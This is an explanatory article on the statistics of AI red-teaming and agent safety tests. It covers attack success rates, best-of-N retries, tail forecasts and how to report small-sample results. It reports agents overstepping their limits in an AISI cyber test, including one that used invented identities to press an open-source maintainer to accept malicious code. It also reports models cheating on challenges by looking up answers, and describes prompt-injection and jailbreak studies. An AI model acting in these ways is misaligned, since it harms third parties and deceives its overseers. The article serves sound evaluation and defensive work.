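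The attacking runs may also differ from the rest. If considering harm usually stops a model from attacking, counting only attacking runs excludes most of the runs in which it considered harm. A model could then consider harm often overall but rarely in the runs where it attacks. Equal numbers of attacking runs would not remove this bias, so evaluators also need the rate of considering harm across all runs.

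### Filling the gaps

None of these methods can replace trials that were never run. Suppose the email test has 500 trials of the unfiltered agent and 20 of the filtered agent, with a true rate of 50% in both conditions. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 5 points would take 105 more trials of the filtered agent. Adding trials of only the unfiltered agent could never reduce it that far. AutoInject's success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet outside banking will remain unknown until someone runs those tasks.

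When conditions were tested at different times, the right fix depends on what changed in between. If only the scorer changed, evaluators can apply the new one to saved transcripts from the earlier condition without running the agent again. If the simulator or the model version changed, they have to rerun the earlier condition, preferably with trials from both conditions mixed in random order so that any further change affects both.

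## Rates too low to observe and attackers who try many times

The rates compared so far count every attempt separately, but an attacker who wants the contract needs only one leak. If the filtered email agent leaks in 1% of attempts and the attacker sends one email a day, the contract will probably leak within ten weeks. This assumes every email has the same 1% chance. If some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, the chance of a leak after many attempts can be far lower.

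### At least one success in k attempts

An attempt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a rate of 1% per attempt, the chance is 9.6% after 10 attempts, about 60% after 90 and 95% after 299. The same equation lies behind the rule of three, so after n trials without a success, evaluators still can't rule out a rate at which an attacker with n attempts would succeed 95% of the time. For an attacker with k attempts, the upper bound on the chance of success is

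1 − 0.05^(k/n)

If the filtered agent leaks nothing in 2,995 trials, an attacker with 300 attempts could still have up to a 26% chance of causing at least one leak. Keeping that upper bound at 1% for an attacker with k attempts takes about 298 · k trials with no leaks. For 100 attempts, that is nearly 30,000 trials, which would cost about $55,000 at the $1.84 per run used earlier.

### What an average rate leaves out

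Three agents that each leak in 1% of attempts can still differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker who tries many times. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario at 1% | Rates follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% of scenarios always leak, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
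| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

Under the Beta distribution, most scenarios have success rates close to zero and a few have much higher ones. Although the within-scenario correlation is only 0.09, the share of scenarios with at least one success after 100 attempts is about a third of what it would be if every scenario had the same rate.

The general formula for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where p is the success rate in a scenario and E is the average over scenarios. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses it for models that retry problems. For a given average rate, the result is highest when all scenarios have the same rate and lowest when attempts always succeed in some scenarios and never in the others. If the average rate is 1%, at least one of 100 attempts will therefore succeed in somewhere between 1% and 63% of scenarios. *A Hierarchical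 Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the mean pass rate in capability tests likewise doesn't show how success probabilities vary between tasks. Because equal rates are the worst case, the plan with 298 · k clean trials remains safe if every trial uses a different, randomly chosen scenario.

Real agents tend to fall between the extremes. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 200 attempts per scenario produced at least one success in 13 of 40 scenarios. If every scenario had the same success rate, the expected number would have been about 27.

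In CAISI's January 2025 tests, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every case had a 57% rate, the chance of 25 straight failures would be less than one in a billion, so the 20% of cases in which every attempt failed must have been much harder to attack. An attack that works 10% of the time fails 25 times in a row only 7% of the time, so most of those cases probably had success rates below 10%. A better attack made more difference than repetition. In another part of the same work, attacks developed for the model raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on user tasks not used to develop them.

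A scenario with no observed successes may still have a success rate above zero. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Two modified versions then made 664 runs on those 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once. The paper doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications, because an agent that solves a task 10% of the time would still fail all eight runs 43% of the time.

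### Attempt budgets and stopping at the first success

Nguyen and colleagues describe a common definition in which a request counts as a success if any response within the budget passes the scorer, and the attacker may stop as soon as one does.

Stopping at the first success doesn't change the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds, but it can greatly change the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose each attack on the email agent succeeds half the time in ten scenarios and never in ten others, with a budget of ten attempts per scenario. If the evaluators always run all ten, 25% of attempts succeed. If they stop at the first success, they make about two attempts in each of the first ten scenarios and ten in each of the others, so only about 8% of attempts succeed. Either way, at least one attempt succeeds in half the scenarios.

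The number of responses allowed per request also affects which attack looks strongest. In Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request got up to 25 responses from the target model, while an attack called DeepInception got only one. On the model Vicuna, the rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When both got at most five responses, DeepInception's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. DeepInception's results also suggest that requests differ in difficulty, because a 32% success rate on every request would have risen to 85% with five responses, not 66%.

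Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no attack. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of their three scorers. With 100 responses per request, half the requests succeeded at least once according to a language model that judged whether the answers were useful, and about 42% did according to an informal reading by hand. A success rate of 0.7% per response on every request would explain the 50%, but so would a rate of 5% on half the requests and zero on the rest. Another 900 responses per request would distinguish these cases, because the share of requests that succeeded would approach 100% in the first case and stay at 50% in the second.

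Repeated attempts also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag 63% of harmless requests at least once when each gets 100 responses. A keyword scorer that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, even though some of the responses were incoherent.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of success against the number of attempts. Evaluators can draw one from a single set of runs if they don't stop at the first success. With c successes in n runs of a scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

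1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n contain no success. With two successes in 25 runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 37%. The formula works only up to k = n, so an estimate for more attempts requires a model of how the additional attempts would turn out.

### Attempts before success in LLMail-Inject

Human attackers learn from failure, so their attempts are not independent. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The organisers told participants which defences were in use, gave feedback on every submission and did not penalise failure. In the main phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions across 40 combinations of task, model and defence. About 3,000 submissions (0.8%) succeeded.

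The success rate is very different when counted by team. On the task of extracting a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried eventually got past a text classifier, 32% got past a defence that asked a language model to judge each email, and 17% got past all the defences combined. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer the team rate because the share of submissions that succeed depends partly on where teams spent their effort. A team might fail hundreds of times on one combination, then reuse the email that finally worked on the next.

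They also counted each team's submissions before its first success:

| Defence | Average submissions before success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 |
| TaskTracker, which monitors the model's internal activity | 159 | 519 |
| Language-model judge | 506 | 948 |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of attempts needed would be about equal to the average. For the text classifier, it is almost five times the average, so a typical team needed far fewer than 89 attempts and a few needed thousands. Using 1/90 as the success rate per attempt would therefore be misleading.

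The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded. Suppose three of ten teams succeed on their hundredth attempt, and the other seven give up after 1,000 attempts each. The successful teams average 99 failed attempts before succeeding, but the ten teams together made 7,300 attempts for three successes, or about one per 2,433. The more teams that never succeed, the more the average among successful teams can understate the work needed to beat the defence.

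In a second phase with stronger defences and 90,916 submissions, nobody beat the full combination of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The number of teams that tried is a more cautious sample size than the number of submissions for calculating an upper bound on the attack success rate.

### SABER and the Beta model

Directly measuring how often an attacker succeeds within 1,000 attempts requires 1,000 attempts on every scenario. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict this rate from 100 attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success rate per attempt varies across requests according to a Beta distribution.

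The input is the number of successes in n attempts on each request. Feng and colleagues choose the Beta parameters α and β that make these counts most probable. Under that distribution, the share of requests that resist N attempts is

Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N)/[Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, this share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The preferred version of SABER therefore takes the share that resisted the n attempts actually made and scales it down:

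predicted success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) · (n/N)^α

If half of the requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 20% should still not have succeeded after 1,000, so the predicted success rate is 80%. With α = 0.2, the predicted rate is 68%. A smaller α means that more requests have per-attempt success rates very close to zero, so extra attempts on them achieve little.

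Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests to chat models, with 12 combinations of attack, model and scorer. Their "100 samples" means 100 attempts on each request, or 15,900 per combination. SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline.

The baseline is easy to beat. It estimates each request's chance of success within N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the request's observed success rate. A request with no successes in 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, so its forecast stays at zero, while a request with one success has a rate of 1% and is forecast to succeed almost certainly within 1,000 attempts. The overall forecast is therefore almost the same as the share of requests that had already succeeded within 100 attempts, and its 12-point error mostly reflects how much that share rose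 with further attempts.

SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Halving the number of requests to 80 raised the average error only to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9. Unequal numbers of attempts per request also increased the error, even when the average number of attempts was the same.

These results don't show how SABER performs when successes are rare, because at least 72% of requests had succeeded by 1,000 attempts in all 12 combinations. If no attempt succeeds, the fitted α approaches zero and SABER predicts a success rate of 0% at any budget. Its confidence interval includes the uncertainty in α but treats the observed success rate at n attempts as exact. For a claim about new requests, an observed rate of 63% across 159 requests has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

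#### The assumption about rates near zero

SABER requires the distribution of success rates near zero to follow a power law, with density proportional to p^(α − 1). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that such a tail is necessary and sufficient for this kind of scaling across attempts. A Beta distribution also gives every request a success rate above zero, so predicted success always approaches 100% with enough attempts. That prediction would be wrong for an agent whose code blocks every message to an unapproved address.

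The assumption can greatly change the prediction. A Beta distribution with α of about 0.21 matches both of Anthropic's coding figures and predicts that at least one of 2,000 attempts would succeed in about 57% of scenarios. If the 27 scenarios that resisted are immune, the figure will stay at 32.5%. The results fit both explanations, and Anthropic's automated attacker may not have made independent attempts.

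*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) had already used the Beta-Binomial fit to predict how many problems models solve with repeated attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) criticises this kind of extrapolation. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, n runs per problem determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n across problems. The success rate within n attempts depends only on those averages, but predicting it for more attempts requires averages of higher powers, which the data don't determine however many problems are tested with the same n.

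If attacks succeed on average once in 100,000 attempts in one scenario and never in another, 100 attempts on each will almost never distinguish them, because the first has only a 0.1% chance of producing a success. After 100,000 attempts, that chance rises to 63%, while the second scenario's remains zero. When a Beta distribution is fitted to the results, the shape of its curve determines which of the two is assumed.

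### Extreme-value forecasts

An attacker can also search for the email that works best. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to estimate how dangerous the worst of many thousands will be.

Their input is each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score:

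ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back to a probability:

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, and p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n))

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 emails and find that one in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. This tenfold increase in the number of emails halves −ln p, from 9.2 to 4.6. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase will halve it again, to 2.3 (a probability of 10%) for one email in 10,000 and 1.15 (32%) for one in 100,000. An attack that rarely worked in the test would then succeed about a third of the time with the best of 100,000 emails.

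The straight line assumes a Gumbel tail, one of the three shapes that extreme-value theory allows for the highest values in a large sample. Jones and colleagues compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies on typical queries to predict extreme ones. They asked Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances and usually measured the probability of one specific sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling. The method's forecasts for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

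Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, closer to practice, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

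Another experiment gave the model different system prompts and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The forecasts had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers would most want a forecast when no prompt in the test has a probability above 50%. In those cases the errors were closer, at 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

Evaluators usually have to estimate an agent's leak probabilities from repeated runs, because a leak depends on many steps. An email with a true leak rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no leaks in 100 runs, and an observed rate of zero gives a score of minus infinity. Jones and colleagues increased the outputs per query from 100 to 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced a success. Testing 1,000 emails with 100 runs each would cost $184,000 at $1.84 per run. Evaluators could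 save money by ending runs early for emails that are unlikely to be among the ten worst.

The forecast applies only to more queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adjust their queries to the model, or deployments with different kinds of users. Because the line depends on ten points, a different sample of emails can change it considerably.

The question of what counts as new also applies to the later paper *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which used 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each. It used a random 30% of the queries to predict the worst ones in the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but a random split of the paraphrases puts nearly every request in both parts, so the result is better evidence about new wordings of known requests than about new requests.

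Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making failures artificially common during the test and then correcting the estimate for the increase. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) prefers extrapolation for agents because importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous if they are severe. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), some method of this kind is necessary because direct testing on realistic prompts, including OpenAI's deployment simulation, loses resolution once events become rare enough.

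### The milestone method

Complete successes on long tasks may be too rare to observe even once. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed a way to estimate such low success rates. As *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes it, evaluators divide a dangerous task into ordered milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state before each one. They then multiply the milestone success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

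Suppose a task has three milestones, each with a 10% success rate. The agent completes the whole task 0.1% of the time, so there is a 90% chance that 100 full runs include no completions. If evaluators instead run each milestone 100 times, they should see about ten successes at each. Multiplying the three success rates then estimates the completion rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for the full runs. If each milestone is a third of the work, both methods use about the same amount of compute.

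The main criticism of the milestone estimate is that real tasks often have more than one route to the goal. If the agent could also finish by an unexpected route with a 0.5% success rate, the true completion rate would be about 0.6%, six times the milestone estimate. Running the three milestones more times would not reveal the difference. The prepared states can also bias the estimate, because a tidy solution written by a person may make the next step easier or harder than the agent's own work would.

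*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* states these conditions explicitly. Its guarantees hold only if the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, and if the agent's chance of success at each step never exceeds the chance measured from the prepared state. This limit must hold whatever has happened earlier in the task, not just on average. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden factor makes either every attempt in an attack campaign succeed or every attempt fail. If the factor is favourable 10% of the time, two milestones tested separately each have a 10% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives 1%, but the agent completes both milestones 10% of the time.

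The milestone rates also don't determine what happens over many attempts. For k milestones with a small success rate p and a total of B attempts, the chance of completion is about

B · p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and (B · p)^k/k! if it keeps its progress.

With four milestones at 0.1% each and 100 attempts, the chance of completing the task is roughly one in 10 billion without saved progress and four in a million with it. Multiplying milestone rates is still useful for tasks with a fixed order, but a low product doesn't cap the completion rate of an open-ended task.

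### Expected cost per success

When attackers can retry freely, the price of an attempt may limit them more than its success rate does. The security company behind Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs/number of successful runs

In one of Irregular's cyber challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average cost of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Successful runs of the second challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs often continue to the limit. Counting only the cost of successful runs would therefore greatly understate the cost of the attack.

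The expected cost per success is undefined when there are no successes, because the total cost is divided by zero. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before they stopped, since failing after $10,000 of attempts is different from giving up after $2. An upper bound on the success rate also gives a lower bound on the expected cost per success. If 100 runs at $1.84 each produce no success, the one-sided upper bound on the success rate is 2.95%, so the expected cost per success is at least $62.

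With one success in 100 runs, the estimated cost per success is $184. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is 0.025% to 5.4%, so the cost could be anywhere from about $34 to $7,300. A second success in those 100 runs would halve the estimate to $92, while going from ten successes to eleven would lower it by only 9%.

Irregular's table gives success rates but not the number of runs. A rate of 4.16% could be one success in 24 runs or five in 120, and the estimated cost per success is $965 either way. With one success in 24, the actual cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. With five in 120, the range narrows to about $425 to $2,900.

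Prices also change, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars. It considers the measure most useful for attackers who can try many targets with little risk. An attacker who faces serious consequences after one detected failure cares more about the chance of success in a few attempts.

The number of available targets matters because leak rates can differ between targets. Suppose each attempt costs $1.84. If every company's email agent leaks in 1% of attempts, a leak costs an average of $184 whether the attacker keeps trying one company or moves between them. If 1% of companies have an agent that always leaks and the rest have one that never does, an attacker who tries each company once also pays an average of $184 per leak. But an attacker who wants a contract from one particular company will either get it on the first attempt for $1.84 or never get it.

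## How to disclose conditions that had too few trials

Irregular's cost figures would be easier to interpret with a run count beside each success rate. Some prominent safety claims by model developers also omit run counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* audits eight developers' published results and notes what each denominator counts.

### Developers' claims of zero

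The audit covers documents from January 2025 to August 2026. For each developer, it prioritizes the earliest document that reports a zero or near-zero result with a count. Three developers had such a document. Their results come from tests of model capabilities rather than of agents' resistance to attacks, but the same statistics apply. The bounds in the last column are not part of the audit; they use the exact one-sided formula for zero events.

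| Developer and document | Successes | What the denominator counts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini system card | 0 of 10 | Runs of one task | 25.9% of runs of that task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card | 0 of 4 | Tasks, with 30 attempts at each | 52.7% of similar tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | 0 of 13 | Challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 20.6% of similar challenges |

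OpenAI's ten runs limit the success rate on one task but provide no information about other tasks. Anthropic tested only four tasks, but each had 30 attempts. If that means 120 attempts in total, the average success rate on those four tasks is at most 2.5% per attempt. This is consistent with a bound of about 53% per 30 attempts, because someone with a 2.5% chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in 30 attempts about 53% of the time.

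Google DeepMind varied the number of attempts with the complexity of the challenge. After five failed attempts at a challenge, the success rate could still be as high as 45%, compared with 9.5% after 30. A reader who sees only "0 of 13" can't tell which challenges had fewer attempts. The bounds on the success rate for similar tasks also hold only if the developers drew their tasks at random from a larger set, which they probably didn't.

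For four other developers, the selected claim has no denominator. Amazon claims that its model stays within a safety threshold, xAI that Grok 4 performs below professional level, and Meta that Llama 4 enables no plausible catastrophic risk. Microsoft reports a 0% defect rate on self-harm for Phi-4-Mini. A rounded 0% could mean no defects in 20 responses or four in 1,000. The upper bound would be 13.9% in the first case and about 0.9% in the second, so the result with four defects would be much stronger evidence of safety. For the eighth developer, Mistral, the audit found no qualifying document among 50 news posts.

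The audit can't show how common zero results or missing counts are, because it covers at most one claim per developer and its selection rule favours zeros. A developer may also report the missing denominator elsewhere. The author has kept the selected documents and excerpts but has not published them, so checking the audit requires repeating the search.

OpenAI added a broader caution to the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publishing it. OpenAI now says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the failures that remain, signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring. This caution applies however many trials are run.

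Even within one setting, the uncertainty of a percentage depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI reports a score of 99.99% for Astra on tests of whether users can override higher-priority instructions. One failure in 10,000 attempts and ten in 100,000 would both produce that score, but the upper bounds on the failure rate would be 0.047% and 0.017%, respectively.

### AISI's 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs

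In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with seven models in the test.

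Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives 15.6%, but that is not the share of runs with an unsanctioned action, because one run can contain several.

The number of actions also depends on how investigators divide up what an agent did. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) describes the two actions by its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The first combines reusing an access token, trying to get around account and request limits, and registering accounts with outside services, which another investigator might have counted as three actions.

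AISI's summary of the incident gives the number of runs for only two of the seven models, so rates can't be calculated for the other five. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 actions in 43 runs. Sol took two actions in 35 runs, both in the same run, so the other nine affected runs must have involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Affected runs | Share of runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
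| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The last row doesn't show that all five models have low incident rates. They had 44 runs in total, so at least one model had eight or fewer, and a model with no incidents in eight runs could still have an incident rate as high as 31%.

These intervals treat the runs as independent, which they weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Sol's first action involved a token that another developer's agent had left in public, so its one affected run depended partly on what that agent had done. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

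The 122 runs also covered only two cyber challenges, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, and those runs arguably form a separate condition. AISI stopped the test when it discovered the behaviour, so the results may have affected the number of runs and their length.

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. It concludes only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new".

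### Counts and units

Evaluators should give the number of events and the number of trials for every condition. In late 2025, CAISI searched its stored transcripts for cheating and found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by looking up the answer online, compared with one for o3. All models faced the same 40 challenges, but the number of runs per challenge varied by model. If GPT-5 had ten runs of each challenge and o3 had two, the rates would be 3 of 400 (0.75%) for GPT-5 and 1 of 80 (1.25%) for o3, so o3 would have the higher rate despite having fewer cases.

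CAISI warns that the number of samples may differ between tasks and models, and that its figures show what its search tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Each model had one run on each of 498 coding tasks, so readers can calculate that o3's two detected cases of copying a later version of the code are 0.4% of its runs, and that the rate for a model with no detected cases has an upper bound of 0.6%.

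Colour coding can make unequal samples look equally reliable. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), which tests whether coding agents notice malicious setup instructions, reports 30 runs per agent configuration for four attacks and ten for the other eight. It colours a cell green, meaning reliable detection, when the detection rate is at least 90%. With 30 detections in 30 runs, the one-sided lower bound on the detection rate is 90.5%, so the data support the label. With 10 of 10, the lower bound is 74.1%, and with 9 of 10, which also gets green, it is 60.6%.

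Reporting the number of scenarios helps keep readers from mistaking repeated runs for separate evidence. *RuntimeTickets* (2026), a paper on security checks for agents that use add-on skills, compares its defence with an allow-list, which permits only approved recipients. The p-value is 0.03 when counting individual attack runs and 0.06 when counting matched pairs of test cases. In every pair where the two defences differed, the attack got past the allow-list but not the new defence, so the second p-value implies five such pairs (2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625). The new defence looks better either way, but the evidence comes from few separate cases.

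Readers can also mistake one result reported twice for two separate results. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when a comparison reuses a condition from the main experiment, the repeated entries are the same result, not a replication. Evaluators who compare a filter with three alternatives in three tables should likewise say whether they ran the filter once or three times.

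Papers should report the attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets, alongside the trial count. Otherwise, readers may mistake the success rate of a single email for that of an attacker who can send a hundred.

### Intervals and their methods

An interval prevents readers from treating 0% or 100% as certain, and naming the method used to calculate it lets them check the result. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports denominators and uncertainty in a separate table, which it calls a ledger. The table lists the number of attacks of each kind, the number of matching clean cases, the count behind each rate and an interval. For example, the system rejected outdated documents in 189 of 190 attacks, or 99.5%, with an interval from 97.1% to 99.9%.

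The ledger labels its intervals "paired", which usually means that they describe a difference between matched outcomes. However, the intervals for outdated documents, prompt injection and clean tasks all match Wilson's formula for a single rate. Readers can discover this because the ledger reports the counts.

Knowing the interval method can help readers recover a missing count. *RuntimeTickets* states that all its intervals are 95% Wilson intervals. The interval for its "overkill rate", a measure of excessive blocking, runs from 0.0% to 9.2%, which only a result of 0 in 38 would produce.

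### Planned, completed and excluded trials

Suppose evaluators run the email agent 100 times, and it opens the fake invoice in 60 runs and leaks the contract in six of those. The attack success rate across all runs is 6%, which describes the risk when an attacker sends such an email. If the evaluators count only the runs in which the agent opened the invoice, the rate is 10%, which describes the risk after that point. Readers who don't know which runs the evaluators excluded could confuse the two rates.

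*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* counts runs in which the agent never picks up the malicious instructions as failed attacks. It excludes from the denominator jobs that never reached evaluation and attempts made while searching for a good attack. *RuntimeTickets* analyses all attack runs, then separately analyses those in which the agent attempted the unwanted action. The p-value for its comparison with the allow-list is 0.03 in the first analysis and 0.007 in the second.

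Evaluators can show how much excluding a run matters by recalculating the result with that run counted as the worst-case outcome. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* describes an experiment on a banking agent with and without injections. Without injections, 191 of 192 runs finished with no security violation and one timed out. The paper counted the timeout as a violation, which lowered the estimated effect of the injections from 2.00 to 1.98 extra violations per four tasks. A single timeout would change the estimate much more in a condition with 20 runs.

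Readers can tell from the number of planned trials whether a condition was small by design. A condition that completed all 20 of its planned trials may have tested a claim that didn't require more. One that completed 20 of 299 ended early, and readers need to know why. They also need to know the stopping rule, which can change the exact bound, as shown earlier.

Evaluators should also say whether they chose the stopping point before or after seeing results. Suppose they run 20 trials, discard the batch if any attack succeeds, restart after a small change that has no effect, and report the first clean batch. An agent with a true leak rate of 5% has a 36% chance of a clean batch on the first try and a 74% chance within three. The published result would be "0 of 20" either way, but it is much weaker evidence after restarts, so evaluators should list every batch.

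*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, shows how to make such decisions in advance. Before the pilot, the researchers decided that if damage rates were near zero everywhere, they would make the existing distractions harder before inventing new tasks. They also agreed that a split between tasks that never caused damage and tasks that always did would count as a finding, not a design failure. They tuned the difficulty on only two models, so readers can rule out that they adjusted the tasks to make later models fail.

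### Marking a weak result or giving only a bound

Suppose evaluators run 20 trials on the email filter when the claim about it requires 299, and none of the attacks succeeds. They can mark the result with a symbol and a note. This keeps all the information in the table, but people often leave out the note when they copy the percentage into a chart or a press release.

Printing "below 13.9%" instead of "0%" removes the number most likely to mislead readers, but some will mistake the bound for an estimate. Sorting a table by upper bound can also change its order. A filter with no leaks in 20 trials has an upper bound of 13.9%, so it would rank behind one with ten leaks in 200 trials, which has an upper bound of 8.3%.

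That order makes sense if the table ranks filters by the highest leak rate compatible with the evidence. It also encourages vendors to run more trials, since testing a filter less can improve its bound only if the omitted trials would have produced leaks. The order misleads readers who think it shows which filter probably leaks less. A column heading such as "highest rate compatible with the data" helps prevent this, as does printing the counts next to the bound.

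### Withholding the estimate

Evaluators can also withhold the estimate. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a study of detectors that screen inputs for prompt injections, does this for one measure. The measure, severity, is the average confidence with which a detector classified missed attacks as harmless. If a detector missed fewer than ten attacks in a condition, the paper labels severity "not estimable" and omits both the estimate and its interval.

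The rule suits an average over missed attacks, because there is nothing to average when there are no misses, and one unusual attack can change the average considerably when there are only three. Biswas doesn't apply the rule to the miss rate itself. Biswas reports miss rates as low as 1%, which must come from fewer than ten misses because the largest attack set has 396 prompts.

Requiring at least ten events before publishing a rate would work badly for attack success rates. An agent with no leaks in 2,995 trials would have no published rate, while an agent with ten leaks in 20 trials would have one. The rule would also bias the published rates upward. If many conditions had a true leak rate of 5% and 200 trials each, about 55% of them would reach ten leaks, and their observed rates would average 6.1%. Evaluators could also keep a bad result out of the table by stopping after nine leaks.

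Requiring a minimum number of trials is safer than requiring a minimum number of events, because it doesn't bias the published rates as long as the results don't influence when trials stop. Different claims need different minimums.

The argument for withholding these results is that a blank cell is hard to quote as proof of safety. An estimate of 0% with an upper limit of 16.8% is too imprecise for most decisions about a filter, and it may give a buyer false confidence. Withholding also keeps conditions with too few trials out of averages and rankings that other people build from the table.

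One argument against withholding results from small samples is that even a few trials can contain an event that matters. Under a ten-event minimum applied to affected runs, AISI would have withheld both rates from its incident, because Mythos 5 had nine affected runs and Sol had one. If AISI had also withheld the counts and descriptions, open-source maintainers would not have learned that an agent had tried to deceive one of them. Later evaluators can also combine counts from several small tests, but only if those counts are published.

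A good compromise is to omit only the percentage, while giving the counts and the interval in the table and describing every severe event in the text. Readers can then see that a contract leaked in one of 20 trials without seeing it reported as a 5% leak rate.

### Rankings and further trials

Leaving conditions with too few trials out of a ranking keeps them from landing at the top or bottom by chance. They should still appear in the main table, because readers may otherwise assume that nobody tested them. Evaluators should set the minimum number of trials for the ranking before they see which conditions it would exclude.

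Running more trials is the only option that adds evidence. A filter with no leaks in 20 trials needs 279 more without a leak to support the claim that its leak rate is below 1%. At the $1.84 per run used earlier, those trials would cost about $513, probably less than the staff time spent discussing the caveat. Resuming the test doesn't raise the chance of wrongly passing the filter, as long as a leak in any of the 299 trials still means that it fails.

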